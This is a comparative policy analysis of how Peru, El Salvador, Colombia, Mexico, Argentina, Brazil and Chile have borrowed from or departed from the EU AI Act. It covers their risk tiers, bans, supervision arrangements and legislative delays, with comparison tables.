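| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Banned | Banned (Art. 5) | Copied, in the same order |
| Scoring people | Banned if the results are discriminatory or disproportionate | Banned for certain social scoring (Art. 5) | Altered: covers any kind of input data |
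| Predicting crime from profiling or personality | Banned | Banned if based solely on these (Art. 5) | Copied without "solely" |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned, with many exceptions | Banned for police, with fewer exceptions (Art. 5) | Altered |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | High-risk | Banned (Art. 5) | Wording copied, tier changed |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | Not listed | Banned (Art. 5) | Left out |
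| Lethal autonomy in civilian life; mass surveillance without a legal basis | Banned | No direct counterpart in Art. 5 | Added |
| AI in products that need safety checks | Not listed | High-risk (Art. 6) | Left out |
| Critical infrastructure | High-risk | High-risk (Annex III) | Altered: adds health and banking |
| Education | High-risk for minors, unless the system only supports a human assessment | High-risk at all ages (Annex III) | List copied, scope narrowed |
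| Hiring, dismissal and working conditions | High-risk | High-risk (Annex III) | Copied in substance |
| Credit scoring, except to detect fraud | High-risk | High-risk (Annex III) | Copied with its exception |
| Social benefits and emergency health care | High-risk | High-risk (Annex III) | Altered: adds diagnosis and other care |
| Life and health insurance pricing | Not listed | High-risk (Annex III) | Left out |
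| Policing, migration, courts and elections | Not listed as areas | High-risk (Annex III) | Left out |

The clause on emotion recognition is the clearest case of copying. The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) exempts systems intended for "medical or safety reasons" from its ban, and Peru's regulation repeats the exemption almost word for word. But the Peruvian drafters moved the clause from the banned uses to the high-risk ones, at the end of an item on health care, so an employer in Lima may use emotion-recognition software that is banned in workplaces in Madrid.

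Other changes respond to Peruvian concerns. Police may use real-time biometric identification to investigate many crimes, including contract killing, extortion and illegal mining. CELE points out that the regulation does not require a judge's prior approval and fears that police could use the exceptions to identify protesters. The ban on crime prediction, however, is broader on paper than Europe's because it omits the word "solely".

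Peru also added a catch-all to its high-risk list. A use that threatens life, safety or fundamental rights is high-risk if it is also likely to cause discrimination or is very hard for humans to supervise. This could cover uses in courts or border control, but a company would have to decide for itself whether its use qualifies or ask the Secretariat. The draft's high-risk list included biometric identification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final list does not mention it.

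CELE's comparison needs two corrections. The EU's Act classes AI for influencing elections as high-risk, but CELE describes it as banned. Peru's regulation includes public bodies in its definitions of developers and implementers, and gives central government one year to apply the transparency article, but CELE argues that the transparency duties fall mainly on private companies.

Peru copied much less of what the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Companies must tell users what a high-risk system is for, keep records of its data and logic, and have trained people who can stop or overrule it. They don't need a European-style conformity assessment before selling it. Public bodies must assess the system's impact on rights, while companies can do so voluntarily and may earn official recognition for it. The AI Act's rights assessment also applies mainly to public bodies, but it covers some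 private uses, including credit scoring. Peru's regulation has no separate duties for general-purpose models.

The Secretariat can request information and issue warnings, but it cannot impose fines. It refers suspected breaches to other authorities, such as the data protection regulator. A bill in the Congreso de la República would make breaches of the law and its regulation punishable under each sector's rules.

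Private companies' duties also take effect slowly. The deadline for health, education, justice, security and finance was September 2026. Transport, commerce and labour have until September 2027; production, agriculture, energy and mining until 2028; and everyone else until 2029. Small firms get at least two years. Other countries therefore have little evidence yet from Peru about how a European risk list works with a small administration.

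Peru also could not have learned much from Europe's experience. It held its last public consultation on the draft in late 2024, and according to Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, the AI Act's original eight bans have applied only since 2 February 2025. This points to imitation, with edits for local politics. In July 2026 the EU added two bans on abusive sexual imagery, which apply from 2 December, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Peru's list has no such bans, although a 2025 change to its penal code expressly covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

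### El Salvador's 2025 law

El Salvador took almost the opposite course. On 25 February 2025, its legislature adopted a law to promote AI and related technologies. Fernández de Córdova and colleagues report that the law has no risk tiers or penalty system. It directs the state to set up laboratories and research centres and to form partnerships with companies. It also lets developers own what they create in the country, unless a contract for a joint project provides otherwise.

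El Salvador's law creates a National AI Agency, whose main job is to promote AI, and a register of AI providers. A startup might choose to register because it would gain benefits, such as an exemption from liability for experimental activities. Under the EU's AI Act, registration is a burden that comes with certain high-risk systems, so a startup would rather avoid it.

The law requires providers to tell users when AI has influenced a decision and to give them a way to challenge it. Providers must also comply with data protection law and take ethical and technical responsibility according to their role. The agency supervises these duties, but without a system of penalties it has little power to enforce them.

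El Salvador's AI law fits a wider effort to attract technology companies. In 2023, President Nayib Bukele's government abolished taxes on developing software, hardware and AI. Two months after the law passed, the government's Bitcoin Office announced a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia for a national AI laboratory. These steps suggest that El Salvador was competing for investment more than copying any particular statute, though there is no sign that it was responding to a specific move by a neighbour.

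### Bills in Colombia, Mexico and Argentina

Colombia's government presented Bill 043 in July 2025, and CELE lists it as still under discussion in June 2026. The bill sorts AI into critical, high, transparency and minimal risk, and includes impact assessments and human oversight. Its tiers have the same structure as the European ones, though the names differ from those usually used, and include a middle tier for systems that mainly need to disclose that they are AI. The executive proposal that Future of Privacy Forum examined would also create a national register of high-risk systems and let the consumer and competition authority audit companies' use of personal data.

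So far Colombia has passed only a much narrower law, a July 2025 act that raises the fine for impersonation by up to a third if the offender used AI.

Mexico has many AI bills but no general AI law. Some of the comprehensive bills follow Europe's risk levels, while others would first give Congress the power to legislate on AI nationwide. The bill in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison uses European risk labels but attaches different rules to them. It defines "unacceptable" risk partly in terms of cognitive manipulation and the classification of people by behaviour, but does not explicitly ban such systems. It also seems to reserve high-risk systems for public security bodies and the armed forces, whereas the EU AI Act regulates them so that hospitals, banks and employers can sell and use them safely.

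Another Mexican bill, from December 2024, would require developers to revise their models so that the models cannot generate illegal content, according to CNTI. The AI Act contains no such general duty.

Argentina had the most initiatives in the 2025 count, but none had advanced significantly. The Argentine bill that the Future of Privacy Forum studied would require every AI system, whatever its risk, to be assessed before it goes on the market and listed on a national register. This is stricter than the AI Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. A small shop's stock-forecasting program would have to be registered in Argentina, which the AI Act does not require.

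In *AI Governance in Latin America*, the policy researcher Pomares reports on an analysis of Argentina's AI bills with colleagues at Torcuato Di Tella University. They found that the bills contained almost nothing on developing AI or the conditions it needs, and that legislators did not agree on whether to pass a general law or deal with deepfakes and particular sectors separately.

### How many countries copy the AI Act?

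Published assessments of the Act's influence seem to conflict. In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, Deslandes (2026) quotes the Chilean lawyer Jose Luis Ambrosy's view that Latin American AI governance has so far followed the EU model. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, finds that the Act has inspired few others. It counts only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar frameworks, but says Peru's laws "echo" the European one.

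Much of the gap arises because each side defines copying differently. The counts below combine findings from CNTI, the Future of Privacy Forum, CELE, and Fernández de Córdova and colleagues, and cover Latin America up to June 2026.

| What counts as copying | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one bill or regulation with risk tiers that reviewers trace or liken to the AI Act | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Venezuela | 12 |
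| Such tiers in a general AI law or regulation in force | Peru | 1 |
| A law in force that requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI before sale | None | 0 |

Ambrosy means the shared framework of risk levels and fundamental rights, which is close to the first row. CEPA sets a stricter standard and does not treat South Korea's AI law as a copy, because it lacks the EU Act's heavy checks before launch, outright bans and very large fines. Peru's regulation would meet this standard on bans but not on pre-launch checks or fines. Chile's bill would not meet it on pre-launch checks, since its drafters dropped compulsory conformity assessments.

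Only Peru's 2025 AI regulation closely resembles the EU's AI Act. The country's earlier Law 31814 took its definitions from the OECD and has no risk tiers, so CEPA is speaking loosely when it refers to two Peruvian AI laws that echo the European blueprint.

Some disagreement remains about which bills will pass and in what form. At a 2025 conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, panellists thought EU-style regulation was unlikely to become established in Latin America. The Argentine lawyer Mariano Peruzzotti argued that the region lacks Europe's market power and cannot risk scaring off investors with strict rules. Javeria Sepulveda, a Chilean lawyer, warned that regulators are still building their capacity, but recommended adapting risk-based classification and transparency to local conditions. Peru has done roughly that, but because its timetable is slow, it is not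 yet clear whether a pared-down version works any better.

CEPA concedes that a scandal could change the outlook, because politicians in a hurry would have a finished EU template to copy. They would have even less time to adapt it than Peru's drafters had.

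## Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's legislators have had far more time to adapt foreign rules than Peru's drafters had. The first AI bills in Congress date from 2019. The main one, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), takes its risk tiers from Europe, but artists, manufacturers and senators worried about free speech have since influenced the text. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has still not voted on it.

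### The light bill and its replacement

The Chamber had its own AI bill first. PL 21/2020, which it passed in September 2021, set out principles and guidelines but no risk tiers. It also told public authorities to encourage AI, for example by investing in research, as The Brazilian Report describes. Many companies liked this approach. Much of the private sector wanted a law of principles only, according to Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. (They write for a digital rights group that contributed to the later bill and supports it.)

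Senators worried that the Chamber's bill was moving too fast and was too weak. In February 2022 they set up a commission of legal experts to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led the commission, which delivered its draft that December. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the draft in May 2023 as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023).

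Senators also gained the final say over amendments by starting a new bill, PL 2338/2023, instead of amending PL 21/2020, which began in the Chamber of Deputies. Under Brazil's constitution, if the second chamber amends a bill, the chamber where it began decides whether to accept the changes.

The jurists wrote their text in 2022, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and it resembles the European Commission's 2021 proposal. That proposal banned subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, social scoring by public authorities, and most real-time biometric identification by police in public. Pacheco's bill bans or restricts the same four practices in the same order. The EU later extended its ban on social scoring to private companies, but Brazil's still covers only public authorities.

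The high-risk list is even clearer evidence of imitation. The EU's 2021 proposal included software that lets police search large datasets from different sources for patterns about people. The EU removed this item before adopting the Act, but it is still in the Brazilian text.

Senators may have followed the later European version on crime prediction. The jurists' draft classified software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime as high-risk, as the EU's 2021 proposal did. The Senate text bans this software, as the final AI Act does in narrower terms. Brazil also had its own reasons for a ban. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) argues that predictive algorithms and facial recognition worsen existing inequalities, and reports that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black.

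### What the Senate changed, and for whom

The Senate created a temporary committee on AI in August 2023, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's text. That December, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a version of the bill without impact assessments or the chapters on individual rights and governance. Gomes kept all three, but made many concessions over the following year. The table draws on Zanatta and Rielli's account and on the minutes of the committee's last meeting on the bill, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024).

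| When | Change | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Replaced a single AI authority with a network of existing regulators | Companies in several industries |
| November 2024 | Removed rules on mass layoffs and workers' right to take part in impact assessments | The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) |
| Late 2024 | Cut requirements for impact assessments | Six senators, including Marcos Pontes and Marcos Rogério |
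| December 2024 | Took social media and other internet applications off the high-risk list | Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas |
| December 2024 | Removed threats to reliable information and democracy as grounds for adding high-risk uses | Marcos Rogério |
| December 2024 | Revised the copyright chapter but kept payment for training material | Artists wanted the payment; five senators proposed changes |

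Gomes also made the preliminary risk assessment voluntary in the Senate text. Companies would previously have had to work out a system's risk level before selling it. A company that skips the assessment could still be in breach of the rules on high-risk systems, but the regulator would have no assessment to ask for.

The change on social media was among the most contested. Under the earlier text, an algorithm that chose which videos a teenager saw could have counted as high-risk, which would have brought impact assessments and individual rights. Gomes called the item too generic and a possible threat to free expression, and rejected two amendments that would have kept or reworded it. Marcos Rogério feared that rules on the "integrity" of information would lead to a "ministry of truth". Humberto Costa, of President Lula's Workers' Party, argued that the bill concerned those who produce AI,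 not those who spread falsehoods, and that people who ask an AI system for an article should be able to rely on the facts in it.

To settle the dispute, Gomes added an article that leaves rules on online content to separate legislation. He also deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI deal with foreseeable risks before release.

The AI Act does not list social media recommendations as high-risk either, but Mendes and Kira explain that the EU already covers them in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Brazil's comparable bill had stalled, so the Senate in effect copied the European exemption without the law that justified it. A later Brazilian statute on children's safety online fills only part of the gap.

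The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024 in a meeting that lasted less than eighty minutes, after senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. Gomes thanked supporters including the banks' federation Febraban, the São Paulo manufacturers' federation Fiesp and a coalition of digital rights groups. The full Senate passed the bill five days later under an urgent procedure (Brasil de Fato, 2024). Senators were still filing amendments on the day of the vote, according to the Senado Federal's official record of the bill.

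Senators referred to foreign experience, though rarely to results. In the committee's last meeting, Rodrigo Cunha said that many countries had already regulated AI and that it was going well. The AI Act's first bans did not apply until two months later. Chico Rodrigues recalled a trip with other senators to Pittsburgh and Washington, and said that the American officials they met had adopted none of what the Senate was developing.

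### The Senate text beside the AI Act

| Subject | Senate text | EU law | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Harmful manipulation, social scoring by the state, crime prediction, autonomous weapons and most live face recognition | Similar bans, plus private social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition at work or school; military systems exempt | European, with additions |
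| High-risk uses | Twelve uses; regulators can add others | Annex III and certain regulated products | Mostly European |
| Definition of an AI system | Close to the OECD's | Close to the OECD's | OECD |
| Individual rights | Explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk systems | Explanation under the AI Act; human intervention under the GDPR | European and Brazilian data protection law |
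| Liability | Existing consumer and civil law, with help for victims on proof | Not in the AI Act | Brazilian |
| Fines | Up to 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of revenue in Brazil | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Brazilian data protection law |
| Copyright | Summary of training material, right to object, payment | Summary and respect for opt-outs, no payment | Summary European, payment Brazilian |
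| Supervision | Data protection authority and sector regulators | National authorities and the AI Office | Brazilian |

The exceptions for live face recognition are wide. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's approval if they had no other way to get the evidence. They could also use it to find missing people, recapture fugitives or respond to a crime in progress that carries more than two years in prison.

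Brazil's Senate included a ban on AI systems meant for producing child sexual abuse material in its text of the bill before the EU added one to its own list of prohibitions in July 2026.

Most of the bill's twelve high-risk uses match Annex III of the EU AI Act. The others include self-driving vehicles and medical diagnosis, which the EU regulates mainly through product safety law. Gomes let regulators add uses to the list so that a company with a dangerous but unlisted product would not gain an advantage over its competitors. To satisfy critics of this discretion, he required regulators to give reasons for each addition. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), the digital rights coalition that backed the Senate text, interprets the list of banned uses as allowing additions but not removals.

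If software rejects a woman's claim for social benefits, the Senate text would let her demand an explanation in simple language, challenge the decision and ask for a human to review it. The right to a human reviewer goes further than Brazil's data protection law. But trade secrets can restrict the explanation, and what companies must do depends on the "state of the art".

The Senate softened the bill's liability rules. The jurists' draft made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for harm without proof of fault. The Senate text instead leaves liability to the Consumer Defence Code and the Civil Code, though it requires judges to shift the burden of proof to the company when a victim cannot reasonably show how the system worked. The EU's AI Act leaves compensation to other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

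The formula for fines comes from Brazil's data protection law and was already in the bill when Pacheco filed it, according to the law firm BMA. The fixed cap applies once annual revenue in Brazil exceeds 2.5 billion reais, so a global technology company would face the same maximum fine as a large Brazilian retailer.

The copyright chapter goes furthest beyond European law. The jurists had covered copyright mainly to let research institutions, news organisations, libraries and similar bodies use works for text and data mining. In 2024, after a call from the singer Marisa Monte, artists campaigned for stronger rules. Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, the actor Fernanda Torres and others signed a letter to senators.

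Under the resulting text, a developer must publish a summary of the protected works it used. Copyright holders may forbid the use of their work, and commercial developers that use it must pay them. Holders can negotiate collectively, and the price should reflect the developer's size and the effect on competition. Only holders who live in Brazil qualify for payment, according to Zanatta and Rielli. Research bodies, museums, archives, libraries and schools are exempt if they have lawful access and no commercial purpose.

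### Is the bill a legal transplant?

Mendes and Kira deny that the bill is a legal transplant, meaning a rule that one country takes from another's law, or that it merely reflects the Brussels effect. They concede that it shares the AI Act's risk-based approach, with similar lists of banned and high-risk uses. But they argue that it also gives people rights they can enforce before courts and agencies, amounting to "informational due process", and includes rules on liability. In their view, the jurists designed these rights and rules for a very unequal country, where badly designed systems do most harm to people who already face discrimination.

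Mendes had helped write the draft she was defending, and some of the argument she and Kira made has since weakened. They wrote in December 2023, days after the EU reached political agreement on the AI Act. The final Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, and the GDPR already included a right to human intervention. If "European law" includes the GDPR as well as the AI Act, the rights chapter is less distinctive than they suggest. The Senate has also dropped the strict liability that the jurists proposed.

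Other parts of the bill better support Mendes and Kira's argument. The bill defines discrimination as any distinction that has the purpose or effect of restricting people's equal enjoyment of their rights, and it separately defines indirect discrimination through seemingly neutral rules. Both definitions closely follow the Inter-American Convention against Racism, a regional treaty that has constitutional rank in Brazil. The Senate then added payment for artists and a Brazilian system of supervision, which were not in the text that Mendes and Kira defended.

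The word "transplant" describes the bill's risk tiers quite well, even down to an item that Europe discarded, but it describes the rest of the bill poorly. The jurists imitated Europe's structure, and most of the later changes came from Brazilian groups that wanted something specific from the law.

### Supervision through existing regulators

The jurists' text left the government to name a body that would enforce the law. By mid-2024 companies had persuaded Gomes not to concentrate power in a new agency. The Senate text instead creates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance, known as the SIA, with four parts:

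- The data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates the system, represents Brazil in international AI bodies and sets procedures for impact assessments.
- Sector regulators, such as the central bank and the agencies for health, telecoms, aviation and electricity, apply the law in their own fields.
- A council for regulatory cooperation issues guidelines and brings the regulators together with civil society.
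- A committee of scientists and other specialists gives technical guidance.

The ANPD regulates directly only where no sector regulator exists. The health agency would regulate a diagnostic tool in a hospital, while the ANPD would probably regulate hiring software. A bank that used AI to screen job applicants might have to deal with both the ANPD and the central bank, and the coordinator would be useful in such cases.

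Zanatta and Rielli contrast this arrangement with the EU's "centralizing" AI Office. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the office mainly supervises general-purpose models and leaves most high-risk systems to national authorities.

In December 2025 the government sent Congress a complementary bill to establish the SIA and formally make the ANPD its coordinator. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new duties, so a system designed by senators was open to challenge in court. The same problem arose in 2018, when the president vetoed the part of the data protection law that created the ANPD and then set up the authority separately. The complementary bill would remove the legal weakness, but Congress must now reconcile two texts.

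Regulators have begun to oversee AI without either law. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) describes a supervised trial, or sandbox, run by the ANPD, in which three companies are testing a security platform for AI agents, a railway management system and a medical assistant. The telecoms regulator has set eight binding principles for operators' use of AI. Since August 2026, the medical council has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. These measures resemble the sector half of the SIA, but nobody coordinates them, and industries without a regulator have no similar measures.

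### The Chamber's missed dates

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber in March 2025. A special committee took it up, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Its *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) allowed for hearings until September, followed by a report, a debate and a committee vote. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counts twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

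The report did not follow. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, eventually agreed with Ribeiro on a final report by 19 May 2026 and a vote by the full Chamber on 27 May. Both dates passed. PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) reports that Ribeiro argued for a "living law" on AI at a conference in Lisbon in early June. The Senate text already takes a small step in that direction by requiring the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

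On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) gives his three reasons: Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow strict AI rules from Brazil's electoral court.

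The Chamber had not voted on the bill by the time the elections ended. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion there, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). In November the government was concentrating on online betting, debt relief and the regulation of big technology companies, and was trying to have its bills voted on before a more right-wing Congress took over (Verenicz, 2026, *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos antes de Congresso mais*).

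In early December the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which sets rules to increase competition and stop large platforms favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*). It now goes to the Senate. Motta has promised a concentrated effort on key bills before the year-end recess (Panho, 2026, *As prioridades de Hugo Motta na Câmara até o fim de 2026*), but by 5 December there was no sign of a vote on the AI bill.

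### Why the Chamber has not voted

The electoral calendar explains only part of the delay. From July to October, deputies were campaigning and had little to gain from a complicated bill, and the approaching campaign may also have made a deal harder in May. But the calendar doesn't explain why, after the elections, the Chamber took up the competition bill first.

The evidence is stronger for bargaining between the chambers, because Motta himself gave it as a reason. The Senate can reject the Chamber's changes, so deputies may waste their effort unless they agree on a text with senators beforehand. The complementary bill adds another party to the talks. This explanation does not identify what the negotiators disagree about.

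Copyright is a likely reason for the delay. TozziniFreire blames "the lack of consensus on sensitive provisions" without naming them, and well-known artists disagree with the companies that would have to pay for training material. The issue was already hard to settle in the Senate, where Marcos Rogério supported protecting creators but wanted the rules in copyright law instead. Moving them there could still resolve the dispute, but artists might not trust that offer, since they would be giving up a clause in a bill that one chamber has passed for the promise of another bill.

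Industry lobbying clearly changed the text, but its part in the delay is less clear. In late 2024 the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill, according to Brasil de Fato. The CNI signalled broad agreement after the labour rules were removed. Some business groups want a law of some kind, including FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, which complains that the lack of specific rules creates legal uncertainty. Others object to this particular bill, and an article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) warned that it could create unpredictability instead of the predictability it promises. Brazilian manufacturers and banks have already won much of what they wanted, but AI developers still face the copyright payments, so they have more to gain from waiting.

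American tariff threats fell in the same period, so domestic politics may not be the whole explanation.

The Chamber has no deadline that would force a compromise on the bill. Under its rules, most unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, but those that came from the Senate, as this one did, survive. If the Chamber fails to vote before the new Congress begins in February 2027, the special committee will dissolve, and deputies will have to form another or take the bill straight to the floor. Ribeiro may then no longer write the report.

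## Chile's AI bill

Chile's AI bill has passed the lower house, unlike Brazil's. But the government that wrote it left office in March 2026, and the new government wants a different text. The bill combines two proposals. A deputy filed one in April 2023 (Boletín 15.869-19, its number in Congress), and President Gabriel Boric's government filed the other in May 2024 (Boletín 16.821-19). Both cite European law as a source.

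### The 2023 motion

In the preamble to the earlier proposal, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino, 2023), the deputy Tomás Lagomarsino wrote that it takes the European regulation as its base and that the EU had adopted this regulation through its Parliament in 2021. The European Commission had only proposed the regulation that year, and the Parliament did not approve the final text until March 2024, so the Chilean proposal was based on a draft.

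The motion closely copies the European Commission's 2021 proposal. It defines AI as software built with certain techniques, which it lists in the proposal's words. The EU later replaced that definition with one close to the OECD's. The motion also bans the same four practices as the proposal, in the same order, as Brazil's jurists had done a few months earlier.

The enforcement system was Lagomarsino's own and much stricter than Europe's. Every developer, provider and user would have needed permission from a new National AI Commission before developing, selling or using any AI system, whatever its risk. The commission's unpaid members would have had 60 days to rule on each application, and each certificate would have lasted five years. Because the motion defined a user as anyone who uses an AI system, a student would have had to apply before using ChatGPT. Using a system of unacceptable risk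 would have carried a prison sentence of five to ten years.

Lagomarsino said the aim was digital sovereignty, so that Chile itself would debate the ethics and law of AI. A list of bans from Brussels fits that aim poorly. A Chilean licensing commission fits it better, but the one proposed would have been unworkable.

### Sources of the executive's bill

Boric's government filed its own bill on 7 May 2024. In the message that introduced it, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), the government reviewed rules in the EU, the United States and China, cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. The government adopted a risk-based approach "similar to" that of the European law.

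The review covered what foreign rules required, but there was little experience yet of how they worked. The EU's member states gave the AI Act final approval two weeks after Boric's bill reached Congress. The government did have some evidence about Chile. It was the first country to carry out UNESCO's assessment of national readiness for AI, in which more than 300 people took part.

Parts of the bill match the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 as its negotiating position, rather than the Commission's 2021 proposal or the final Act. The Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education. Chile's bill includes all four settings, while the final Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. The Parliament's amendments also exempted consensual therapy from the ban on subliminal techniques and set a 72-hour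 deadline for notifying serious incidents. Both details appear in Chile's bill but not in the articles of the final Act.

The drafters had probably started from the Parliament's version and not caught up with the negotiations. They did not copy the duties that the Parliament's amendments imposed on developers of foundation models. Those duties were the forerunners of the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

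### Risk levels and banned uses

The bill sorts AI into four risk levels. Fines are set in UTM, a Chilean tax unit, and the maximum is 20,000 UTM (roughly $1.5 million), the same as in Chile's data protection law.

| Level | What it covers | Consequence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Seven practices incompatible with fundamental rights | Ban | 20,000 UTM |
| High risk | Significant risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers | Risk management, data governance, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity | 10,000 UTM |
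| Limited risk | Minor risk of manipulation, deception or error in dealing with people | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 UTM |
| No evident risk | Everything else | General principles only | None |

The seven banned practices are:

- subliminal manipulation that harms people's health
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- sorting people by sensitive biometric data in ways that harm them
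- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment
- real-time biometric identification in public places
- building face databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions in policing, criminal proceedings, border control, workplaces and education

The drafters also added a loosely worded ban on systems that harm people's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially children's. The EU agreed its more precise ban on abusive sexual imagery two years later.

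### Where the bill departs from the AI Act

A company that sells hiring software can look in Annex III of the AI Act to see whether its product is high-risk. Under Boric's bill, it would have to wait for the Science Ministry to issue a regulation listing high-risk uses, based on a proposal from a new advisory council of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. The ministry could then update the list without going back to Congress, but deputies would be voting on duties without knowing which uses they applied to.

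The bill's rules on reporting serious incidents are also weaker than the AI Act's, which require providers of high-risk systems to report them. Under the bill, anyone who identifies an incident "may" report it to the data protection agency, which then informs the company. A company that finds a fault in its own product could therefore keep quiet about it without breaking this rule.

Chile's bill differs most from the AI Act in its rules for police. The AI Act lets police use live face recognition only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, and normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Chile's exception covers the prevention and investigation of any crime, as well as threats to public security, and does not mention a judge. Lagomarsino's motion would have required a court order. The executive's version would mostly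 restrict private users, such as a shopping centre that wanted to recognise its visitors.

The bill also lets people harmed by an AI system sue for damages if the operator was at fault, a subject the AI Act leaves to other laws.

### The agency, supervised trials and small firms

The data protection agency would enforce the law because, in the government's view, every AI system depends on data. It could demand information from any company, question its staff and impose fines. Companies could challenge its decisions in a court of appeals and then in the Supreme Court. In its *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Corte Suprema, 2024), the Supreme Court broadly approved of this procedure, though it preferred to hear only cassation appeals, which are narrower.

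When Boric filed the bill, the agency meant to enforce it was only a proposal in another bill. Congress has since created the agency through Law 21.719, but that law's entry into force is delayed, so an AI law passed now would at first have no working enforcer.

Public bodies could also run supervised trials, or sandboxes, for systems not yet on the market. Suppose a startup wants to test software that reads X-rays. It would agree on a plan with a health authority, which would watch for risks and could stop the trial. The startup would pay no fines as long as it followed the plan in good faith, but it would have to compensate any patient it harmed. Small firms would have priority for places, budget permitting, and the bill allows lighter standards for their high-risk systems. The AI Act has very similar provisions on trials and small firms.

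### What the Chamber changed

The Chamber of Deputies merged the executive's bill with Lagomarsino's motion, and the executive's text became the basis for debate. *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a study from the Catholic University of Chile (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), reports that the Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 people and organisations in 2023 and 2024, and that the government amended its own bill five times. The committee approved the bill in May 2025, and by December it had reached the Senate with 18 permanent articles, down from 31.

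The bill no longer includes the advisory council that was supposed to propose the high-risk list. The definition of high risk is also narrower. It had covered dangers to health, safety, the environment and consumers, but now mentions only fundamental rights. However, deputies added copyright breaches to the definition of an incident.

The new text classifies "uses" of AI, whereas the original classified systems. Developers are still within its scope because the text defines "use" to include developing, testing and distributing a system.

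### The critics and the government's defence

Amunátegui and colleagues, two law professors and a mathematician, want Congress to drop the bill's risk tiers. They compare a framework law on AI to one on electricity or mathematics, arguing that the danger comes from specific uses. A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law and a surgical tool raises questions of medical liability, and Chile already has laws on both.

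This argument is weaker than it looks, because risk tiers exist so that the law can treat a chatbot and a surgical tool differently. The point about general-purpose models is stronger. The same model may be used both to answer customers' questions and to screen job applicants, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance which tier it belongs in.

They also think that Chile has copied a law written for somewhere else. The EU already had rules on data protection and cybersecurity before it regulated AI, and it had far more money to enforce them. A group of experts that the Senate convened in 2023 had already concluded that Chile was not ready for a framework law. Other researchers cited in the study would implement Law 21.719 first, which seems sensible because both laws depend on the same agency.

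Witnesses at the hearings raised more specific problems:

- Amazon found the concepts of unacceptable and high risk too broad.
- ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty.
- Chile's Transparency Council, a public body that oversees access to government information, warned of conflicts with existing law and of needless restrictions on systems that people already use.
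- A witness named Durán pointed out that the data protection agency would gain broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget.
- Amunátegui, who testified before co-writing the study, objected to unnecessary definitions. The bill defines an "emotion recognition system", for example, but never uses the term again.

Amazon and ALAI's members would have to comply with the law, so their complaints about its burden are unsurprising. The unused definition is harder to dismiss because it is a typical sign of copying, in this case of a term that only the European drafters needed.

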